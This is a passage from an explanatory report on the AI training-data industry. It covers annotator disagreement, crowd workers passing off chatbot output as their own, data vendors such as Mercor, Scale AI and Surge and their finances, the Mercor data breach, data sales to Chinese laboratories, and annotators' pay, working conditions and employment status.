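### Error and legitimate disagreement

Low agreement may mean that annotators are careless, or that the question has no single right answer. One way to tell is to give them some of the same items again later. People who contradict their own earlier answers were probably guessing. If annotators repeat their answers but still differ from each other, they are applying different standards, because the instructions are unclear or because they really disagree.

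The choice of annotators can change the labels considerably. Google used annotators in India to label GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion. In 2022 Surge had people familiar with American internet culture relabel the collection, and they judged 30 percent of the original labels severely wrong, according to Contrary Research. The first group had labelled a sarcastic post, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite", as love. Surge sells annotation by people with this kind of knowledge, so it had an interest in finding errors, but this label is clearly wrong. More annotators with the same gap in their knowledge would probably have made the same mistake.

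People who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may all have understood it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right way to treat such disagreement depends on whether the developer is asking annotators to apply its standards, to provide evidence about something, or to decide on behalf of the public how a model should behave.

| What annotators are doing | Example question | What disagreement means | How to combine the answers |
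|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the developer's standards | Which answer best fits company policy? | Error | Majority |
| Giving evidence about a fact | Is this answer true? | Error by at least one person | Majority may be suitable |
| Giving evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Opinion may be divided | Record the percentages |
| Deciding for the public | Should the model be able to say this? | A difference to settle fairly | Majority is the usual starting point, but needs a moral argument |

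Hidden questions that the developer has already answered suit the first row. In the last two rows, a developer that dismisses people for disagreeing with the majority removes the minority views it was trying to collect. Coyne thinks that deciding for the public also requires a random or representative group, and a developer that agrees to follow the group's decisions. Few annotation projects recruit such a group. Coyne recommends separating the judgements within a task. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, for example, pharmacists could check the facts while a broad sample of patients judged the tone.

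How a developer records disagreement affects what a reward model learns. If 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, training on all 100 choices pushes the difference in reward towards ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer records only that A won, training keeps pushing the rewards further apart, as if everyone had preferred A.

### Chatbot answers sold as human work

When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, the buyer pays for human work and gets model output. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how often this happens, using Mechanical Turk workers who were asked to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the summaries involved a language model.

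A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put language model use at about 30 percent when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. But the summaries by people asked not to use AI contained fewer essential keywords. The machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, a drawback for buyers who want varied human writing.

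Xu and Malkin's mid-2025 survey shows how much the platform matters. They paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard version, this method flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

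Nobody knew who had used a chatbot, so Xu and Malkin could only compare detection methods with each other. Two people who read the answers did not suspect 11 of the 46 participants whom the copying and self-report rules had flagged, but they did suspect six others. The readers also disagreed with each other on some answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72.

Flagging participants as chatbot users based on how often they switched browser tabs agreed with the main method for 79.9 percent of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for about 77 percent. Odd questions worked better. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153.

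Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected chatbot use, but Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants might still have used a chatbot. About 29 percent gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, so blocking paste evidently doesn't get everyone to write a good answer themselves.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed chatbot output. This figure doesn't show how common chatbot output is, because the other researchers may have missed it. Of those who had noticed it, 64 percent took unusually fast completion as a sign. Xu and Malkin did not find that suspected chatbot users finished faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the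 difference could be due to chance. Six of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot output kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

These studies mostly concern short, cheap tasks. The evidence on people who train leading commercial models is anecdotal. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the two said this happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

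An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable". Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help cheats avoid detection. This secrecy also leaves contractors who wrote every word themselves with nothing specific to dispute.

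## The data vendors and their prices

Vendors do most of the testing and checking of annotators. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot gives poor advice about combining medicines, and orders 1,000 questions written by pharmacists, each with a rubric. The vendor advertises for pharmacists, confirms their qualifications and drops those who do badly on a trial question. It turns the developer's brief into instructions, assigns topics so that no two people write the same question, and has senior pharmacists review the results. It also pays all the pharmacists, who may live in a dozen countries.

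The vendor also keeps the customer's identity and plans secret. The pharmacists may know the project only by a code name. Secrecy matters to the developer because a competitor who saw an order for 1,000 questions on drug interactions would learn where the developer's model is weak.

### Managed services, marketplaces and in-house teams

In a managed service, the developer buys finished data and the vendor decides who makes it and how. In an expert marketplace, the vendor finds and screens the experts, and the developer pays for their hours plus a fee. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment business, charged a flat percentage as its fee, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

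Marketplaces and managed services differ mainly in who pays for slow or unusable work. Say a pharmacist hired through a marketplace costs the developer $150 an hour, takes two hours over each question, and has a quarter of the questions rejected. Each usable question then costs $400, the same as from a managed service that charges $400 per accepted question. If the rejection rate rises to half, the marketplace customer pays $600 per usable question, while the managed customer still pays $400. A sensible managed vendor includes that risk in its price.

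A developer can also employ annotators itself. This keeps its plans confidential and lets researchers correct a bad instruction the same day, but few companies have enough work to employ specialists such as pharmacists, tax lawyers and Malay poets all year. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes on Chinese AI laboratories, reports that researchers there found purchased data relatively poor and often preferred to build training environments themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house annotation teams to help them. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* argues that the strongest vendors are those that can use scarce expert judgement to improve a model faster than the buyer could alone.

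Some vendors are in more than one type of business. Mercor now also sells ready-made datasets, and in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds copies of office software for AI agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive had been an investor in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

### Scale AI and its rivals

Scale AI first grew by labelling data for self-driving cars. Workers on its platform Remotasks used partly automated software to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones, as *Feeding the machine* describes. As demand moved to chatbots, Scale took on several customers that competed with each other.

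In June 2025 one of those competitors, Meta, bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other senior staff. OpenAI and Google then said they planned to cut ties with Scale, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*. Both presumably feared that their research could reach Meta. Google had been Scale's largest customer. Scale denies sharing confidential information with Meta, and there is no public evidence that it did, but customers can't easily verify the denial and could take their orders elsewhere.

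Mercor's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. SiliconANGLE suggests that some of this growth came from customers leaving Scale. Annualised revenue at Micro1, a smaller vendor, rose from $7 million at the start of 2025 to $50 million by September.

Surge AI already had more revenue than Scale before the Meta deal. Reuters put Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale's at $870 million. Handshake, the newest of the large vendors, spent about a decade as a job site for college graduates, so it already had contact details for people with degrees in almost every subject. The Information reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier. The Information also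 covers Mercor's finances in a separate article, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

| Vendor | Earlier business | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Labels for self-driving cars | $870 million | 2024 |
| Surge AI | Labelled datasets | More than $1 billion | 2024 |
| Mercor | Recruitment | $614 million | First half of 2026 |
| Handshake | Job site for graduates | Nearly $1 billion, annualised | 2026 |

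Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because the figures cover different periods and the annualised ones project a good month's revenue over a whole year. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, or about $167 million for that month, but its average for the first half of the year was $102 million a month.

### Where Mercor's revenue goes

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $360 million. About 91 percent of the half-year revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

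Qiezi (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, gives a fuller account of the same documents and reports that about two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors who do the work. For the half-year, this came to roughly $410 million, or $2.3 million a day. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46 percent for 2027 and 56 percent for 2030.

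| Of each $100 a customer pays | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors and any other direct costs | $73 | $67 | $54 | $44 |
| Left for Mercor | $27 | $33 | $46 | $56 |

Mercor still has to pay for its employees, offices, lawyers and computing out of the $33. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Brendan Foody (2026), the company's co-founder and chief executive, writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. That ratio is striking for a business that sells human expertise, even though the salaries don't include contractors' pay.

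Mercor reports gross revenue, meaning everything customers pay, including the money it passes on to contractors. A travel agent who counted revenue this way would report $1,000 for selling a $1,000 flight, even if $900 went to the airline. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports the defence that audit firms recommend this practice and that Surge and Scale also follow it. The practice is legitimate, but it makes a vendor look larger relative to a software company, which passes on much less of its revenue. At a 33 percent margin, Mercor keeps about $660 million of its $2 billion a year.

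Investors seem comfortable with this. On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The new valuation is ten times Mercor's annualised revenue in June, but about 30 times what it would keep of that revenue after direct costs. The investors include Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom. Part of the deal was a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, so that money doesn't go into the business. Mercor has not said how large this part was, and it named no lead investor (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

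The valuation also depends on a few customers. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. A vendor could lose a large part of its income if one laboratory brought the work in-house. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91 percent, with most of the rest coming from start-ups and large ordinary businesses.

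### What sets the price

Expertise has the most visible effect on price. According to Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*, Foody put Mercor's average pay at $95 an hour, compared with roughly $30 elsewhere. If contractors receive two-thirds of what customers pay, customers would be paying about $142 and $45 an hour. Foody was criticising Scale at the time, and Scale replied that its measures of data quality were at record highs.

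Complexity also raises the price. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that a single record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), while a record of a complete work task can sell for around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). At those prices, 10,000 of the simpler records cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. When the founder of a profitable AI application asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek where models were heading, the friend suggested giving up the product and selling its data.

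Reinforcement learning environments cost far more per purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pay over $1 million for some of them. If such an environment came with 1,000 tasks, the number Surge used for training in its simulated computer shop, the price would be more than $1,000 a task. However, the developer can run each task many times, whereas most demonstrations are of little further use after a few passes.

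Exclusive data costs more because the vendor can sell it only once. Suppose a dataset costs $300,000 to make. An exclusive buyer has to pay more than that, but a vendor that sells copies to five developers at $100,000 each takes in $500,000. Each buyer saves more than $200,000 but gets the same data as four competitors. Selling copies is one way for a vendor to raise its margin without cutting anyone's pay, so exclusivity is an important term in any contract.

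Ready-made data also suits a buyer in a hurry. A new order needs a brief, a pilot and recruitment before the first usable item arrives. If that takes two months, the data may be of no use to a developer with a training run scheduled for next month. The developer can instead buy existing data, or pay more to have experts moved from other projects.

The last large influence on price is the risk of rejection. According to Huxiu, developers in China have begun to measure the value of a purchased dataset by training a model with and without it and comparing the results. They blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess. This is a much better test than reading a sample, but it takes computing time and happens after the vendor has paid its contractors. Vendors that expect such tests will raise their prices or ask for payment before the results are in.

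Reading a sample can still be worthwhile. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test that programmers had already checked by hand, and found substantial faults in 59.4 percent of them. Huxiu also relays unconfirmed reports of worse practices among vendors, including experts lending their names to synthetic data.

### What buyers risk

A developer that uses an outside vendor has to trust people it didn't hire. In Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), former employees say Mercor fired an early recruit for embezzling company money. The recruit had been the lead manager on the account of Anthropic, one of Mercor's most important customers. Mercor told its staff about the fraud but not how much was taken.

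The experts can bring in confidential material from past or current employers. Many of Mercor's contractors used to work for banks and law firms, and some still do. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor tells them not to upload documents from those employers, although Foody conceded that "there are things that happen". A developer could therefore end up training a model on a bank's confidential files. Vendors also accuse each other of taking confidential material. Scale sued Mercor in 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee took more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers to a new job at Mercor.

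### The Mercor breach

The most serious known data breach at a vendor was at Mercor, where attackers may have obtained up to four terabytes of data through third-party software. On 19 March 2026 the attackers tampered with Trivy, a program that developers use to look for security faults, and stole passwords and other credentials. On 24 March they used these to publish altered versions of LiteLLM, a free code library that connects software to AI models. The altered versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but companies' systems often download new versions automatically, and Mercor was among the victims.

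The danger for the developers was that the files would reveal what they were teaching their models and how. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that an "incredible amount" of the most advanced training data was now available to China, and put its value in the billions. Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that specialised expert data is one of the main advantages American laboratories have, and that breaches like this one could destroy that advantage. Both arguments depend on a competitor being able to use the files. That is plausible for finished tasks and rubrics, but nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese developer trained on them.

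Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by 22 July, according to Qiezi, who cites Wired. The other large developers evidently kept buying, since Mercor's revenue reached its June peak three months after the attack. Mercor probably had some protection because a developer can't quickly replace thousands of screened experts in the middle of a project.

To get work, contractors had to give Mercor their personal details and recorded video interviews. TBPN Digest (2026) warns that anyone with both could make convincing fake videos of them. Customers can change their passwords and order new data, but contractors have no similar remedy because the videos show their faces.

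Workers filed several class actions (suits that a few people bring on behalf of everyone affected) over the exposure of their data. These are separate from the lawsuits over whether Mercor should treat its contractors as employees. In early November 2026, Huxiu still listed the litigation over the leak among the vendor industry's troubles and reported no ruling or settlement.

### Sales to Chinese laboratories

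Chinese developers have been buying training data directly from American vendors. Forbes reported in August 2026 that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that discusses the Forbes report, says vendors' sales teams went to a conference in Seoul expecting their usual American customers and met Chinese laboratories with lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

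The $500 million estimate is weak. Two entrepreneurs in the industry said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers every kind of labelling. If it is right, the six laboratories spend an average of $83 million each, about a twelfth of Hovde's figure for a leading American laboratory.

According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), on 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, to Chinese laboratories. The kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied among vendors. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold environments to Alibaba for training models in software engineering. The research company SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve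 the developers' models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

Vendors' own publications show how much such material can help a Chinese model, but not who bought it. In September, Mercor reported that its specialists had written 1,928 tasks to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. After training, the model solved 27.29 percent of 480 separate test tasks at the first attempt, up from 16.11 percent. Anyone can download that model, so Mercor could have done this without Alibaba.

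Critics object that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but not sales of training data, which models also need. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop the data sales under existing law. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, told the New York Post that vendors should have to choose between government contracts and helping companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not respond to the newspaper's questions. At least two of them would face that choice. According to Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won government work in July.

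In December the dispute spread to the vendors. Kulikova reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that founders of Micro1 and Scale publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese customers. Foody confirmed that Mercor has such customers but said they bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Micro1 competes with Mercor for the same American laboratories, so it stands to gain if those laboratories become nervous about Mercor.

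Chinese media treat the criticism as an attempt to extend the chip restrictions to data and skilled people. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, stresses how little money is involved for Mercor, about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue. Foody later gave a figure of less than 1 percent, and both can be right if they cover different periods.

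Mercor also appears to be a minor supplier to China. Even if it had earned all its half-year revenue in the second quarter, 2 percent would be only $12 million, so either most of the $500 million goes to other vendors or the estimate is too high. But the vendor's share of revenue is a poor measure of what the buyer gains, since a few inexpensive, well-made environments could teach a model a valuable skill. The most worrying possibility is training in cyberattacks or dangerous biology. ChinaTalk raised this possibility but did not establish that any of the reported sales involved such training.

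A ban would also push Chinese laboratories towards domestic vendors, which are growing fast. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. Huxiu puts the Chinese industry six months to a year behind the American one. If so, a ban would slow Chinese developers for a while, but it would also send their business to UniPat and its competitors. Meanwhile, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win more clients there, including Chinese model developers.

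## Pay, working conditions and employment status

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and physicists. Many other people in the business earn far less. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labellers in Kenya often make just a few dollars a day.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that 43 of Africa's 55 countries have at least one outsourcing centre for data labour. Content moderators, who check posts and images against a platform's rules, complained of underpaid work and short contracts in a questionnaire for the paper. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, describes data workers in Africa and Asia who have no written terms and no protection under national labour law.

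Raters in the United States, who judge search results and chatbots' answers, earn much more than this, but often little more than the minimum wage. Kirn Gill, who compares versions of Google's search results for the vendor Telus, told the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, that Telus paid $12 to $14 an hour. Gill earned $14 in Missouri in 2025, when the state's minimum wage was $13.75.

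Experts get the best rates. In January, Fortune (2026) found jobs on Mercor's website that paid from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor gave its average as $86. By October, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A February column in Advisor Perspectives was headlined *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

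| Work | Date | Pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling in Kenya | 2026 | A few dollars a day | Journalist's description |
| Labelling from Colombia | 2025 | 5 to 25 US cents a task | Worker's account |
| Rating for Telus in the US | 2025 | $12 to $14 an hour | Worker's account |
| Various data jobs in the US | 2025 | $15 an hour | Median in a survey of workers |
| Expert work for Mercor | January 2026 | $10 to $150 an hour | Advertisements |
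| Grading by civil rights lawyers | August 2026 | $140 to $400 an hour | Advertisement |

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

OpenTrain AI's job listing *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) offers $140 to $400 an hour for reviewing legal documents, inventing realistic cases and grading a model's answers. The $400 figure made headlines. Applicants need an active US law licence.

An hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours of work contractors will get. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 a week each, or 11 hours at $86 an hour. Some contractors must work much more and others hardly at all, but for many it is probably a second income. Melania Poonacha, a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco, spends ten hours a week on this work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting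 Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

Unpaid time reduces the effective hourly pay of lower-paid workers. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 American data workers. They earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received pay for this time. More than half received no pay for taking the tests that qualify people for jobs, and a quarter received none for training.

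A worker with the median wage and median hours earns $435 a week. The table divides this by all the hours the job takes. The waiting times come from the survey, and the three hours of tests and training are an assumption.

| Unpaid time in the week | Total hours | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | $15.00 |
| 3 hours of waiting | 32 | $13.59 |
| 8 hours of waiting | 37 | $11.76 |
| 8 hours of waiting, 3 hours of tests and training | 40 | $10.88 |

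Time limits can reduce pay further. One Telus rater had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A rater who took ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, that comes to $7 for each hour of checking, less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone who ran over. On another project, workers had two hours to get a model to misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

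Unpaid preparation also lowers experts' hourly earnings when projects are short. If a lawyer spends four unpaid hours on an interview, a test and the instructions, then gets ten hours of work at $140 an hour, the lawyer averages $100 an hour. That is still excellent pay, but a quarter of the figure in the headlines.

### How far the American survey can be trusted

The organisers shared their questionnaire on social media and through worker networks between April and July 2025, then interviewed 15 respondents. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), the branch of the Communications Workers of America that organises at Google's parent company, announced the results on 30 September.

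TechEquity and AWU-CWA told respondents in the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that one aim was to support organisations trying to build workers' power. People with complaints had more reason to answer than people who were content. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and some findings depend on far fewer people. For example, only 22 respondents had worked out their real hourly pay, and 73 percent of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

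The respondents worked for 28 vendors, with the largest groups at Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The survey is therefore more informative about ordinary rating than about expert contracts at Mercor. Its estimate of $22,620 in annual earnings assumes 52 paid weeks and excludes income from other jobs, which 55 percent of respondents had.

The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and sudden suspensions happen at several vendors, because people at different companies described them in similar detail. It doesn't show how common they are among all American data workers. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity conclude that these workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The problems are similar in kind, but $15 an hour is many times the pay Koebler reports from Kenya.

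### The vendors' customers

SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, argues that the vendors' customers share responsibility for these conditions. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) examines business relationships rather than workers' contracts, despite its title. SOMO used public sources to identify the vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Tech Policy Press, SOMO found at least 30 such vendors among almost 500 companies that collect and label data.

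Many vendors have less bargaining power than the large technology companies they supply. A single customer can provide between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the technology companies buy from several vendors and can compare prices. Telus has told investors that losing a big customer is a serious risk and that customers may press for lower prices.

A month after Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI and other customers left, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. SOMO presents this as an example of workers suffering for a decision made far above them. Scale replied that there is "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". The timing supports SOMO's suspicion, but public sources don't establish what caused the cuts or what the remaining workers earned before and after.

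Amazon screens the vendors it recommends to cloud customers for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign secrecy agreements, but SOMO found no sign that it also screens for working conditions. By contrast, Microsoft assessed its AI suppliers and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks.

### Disturbing material

People have to label examples of violent or sexual images before a program can detect them. People also write dangerous requests and read a chatbot's replies to teach it to refuse such requests.

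Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan labeller, spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a data company. He then worked a second job playing AI companions in sexual chats with strangers. Asia told Koebler that after months of this, he and other labellers had developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress and sexual problems.

Brookings, the American think tank, also reports that many workers exposed to such material experience depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The work has affected even people who only studied it for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that collects workers' own accounts. One participant told Tech Policy Press about having nightmares of doing the work, and wondered what it had been like for the people who did it.

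In the American survey, 70 percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could refuse it or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and of cats being tortured could opt out, but feared there would then be no tasks left. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1 percent had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive material.

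These accounts leave little doubt that the work harms some people. They don't show how many, because none of them compares data workers with similar people in other jobs. Employers can take precautions without knowing that number. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the contractor Accenture, suggests, for example, moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year.

### Suspensions, secrecy and monitoring

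Vendors often use automatic systems to suspend workers whose scores fall too low. In the survey, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay while suspended. A former Outlier worker got a notice about a breach of community guidelines, wrote to the support address and received what looked like an automated reply. The worker also wrote to a favourite manager, who got the account restored after three months. The worker suspected that software had flagged the account without good reason.

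Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker and organiser, objects that withholding reasons in order to stop cheats also punishes honest people: "we deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood." Another worker in the survey described someone who had nearly $1,000 in a suspended account and regained access only two years later.

Labellers can also lose work without being suspected of wrongdoing. According to Futurism, Mercor once dismissed thousands of labellers, then took them back for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

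Secrecy agreements make it harder for workers to complain or leave. A worker for Digitive, which supplies staff for Google projects, said the agreements prevent people from describing their experience on a CV. Some moderators in Kenya and Nigeria never received copies of their own contracts. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* analyses employment terms that workers obtained through the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand the personal data a company holds on them. According to Brookings, subcontracted workers often don't know which system they are helping to train or which company to complain to.

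The companies can see much of what workers do. According to a lawsuit against Scale, its software took regular screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it uses time-tracking software to make sure contractors don't cut corners. These records can also be exposed in a data breach. Lawsuits over the Mercor breach allege that the exposed files included screenshots, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

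### Training a replacement

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers to teach models to do parts of their own jobs. In the American survey, 52 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace themselves.

Not everyone who does the work expects this. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who supplements her income through Mercor, said the work has "taught me the limitations of AI". But the customer is paying lawyers to correct those limitations, so a model's current mistakes are a poor guide to what it can do after training.

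Advisor Perspectives calls expert training a clear example of new work that AI has created. The column also cites Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, who argues that companies now use AI more to cut costs than to make workers more productive. Both can be true. The new work may not last, because a developer can keep using a pharmacist's rubric after the contract ends. A pharmacist who refuses the contract on principle loses the fee without protecting anyone's job, because the vendor can hire another pharmacist.

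### Why people do the work

Many people in the survey wanted to keep their jobs, provided the pay and conditions improved. They could work from home, take breaks when they needed them and fit tasks around illness or children. One Telus worker in Pennsylvania works while her daughter plays and naps, because childcare would cost too much. A contractor on Google projects switched to online work after catching COVID three times at a workplace. The contractor said that for some colleagues, who have a disability, "it's not just a paycheck". About a third of respondents reported a disability.

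WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a larger European survey, which more than 5,000 people completed as a paid task on several platforms. Many were highly educated but had difficulty getting ordinary jobs, for example because they were migrants or cared for relatives. For such people, work without an office or fixed hours can be the only skilled work available, which can make it harder for them to refuse bad terms.

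Vendors advertise the same advantages. Mercor offers fully remote work and an average rate far above what most American raters earn. In poorer countries, even modest rates can beat local wages. The woman in Chennai who filmed herself slicing mangoes for just over $2 an hour would match the monthly wage of the textile worker in Karur in about 45 hours. But she may not get that many hours of filming, whereas the textile worker has a steady job.

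Gill earned 25 cents an hour more than the legal minimum in Missouri, and expected Telus to drop its workers there when the minimum rose to $15.

### Employee or independent contractor

American law gives employees many protections that independent contractors lack. An independent contractor is legally a separate business selling services to a customer, and the law sets no minimum price for those services and no extra rate for long hours. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, employees in California also have a right to meal and rest breaks, timely pay, accurate records and repayment of work expenses. Clarkson represents workers in two of the lawsuits over employment status.

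A contractor who works 50 hours in a week at $20 an hour earns $1,000. An employee in California would normally earn time and a half for the last ten hours, for a total of $1,100, and would also be paid for compulsory training. The contractor pays both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which costs roughly another 7 percent of earnings.

A company can't make someone a contractor simply by writing the word in an agreement. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, known as the ABC test:

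- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

A bakery that calls a plumber easily meets all three conditions, but a data vendor has more difficulty. The vendor can point out that annotators choose their hours, which helps with condition A, although monitoring them with timers and screenshots counts against it. A freelance programmer with other clients may satisfy condition C. But condition B is hard to meet because annotation is the vendor's main business, and failing any one condition makes the worker an employee.

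California law presumes that a worker is an employee, but federal wage law does not. Courts applying the federal law weigh several factors to decide whether a worker depends on the company for a living or is running a business. The same annotator could therefore be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

Employee status guarantees a minimum, but not good pay or benefits. In the American survey, part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour and contractors $20.50. Most respondents were employees, yet only 23 percent of all respondents had health insurance from their employer. Someone with well-paid contracts may prefer to remain independent.

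### The lawsuits against Scale, Surge and Mercor

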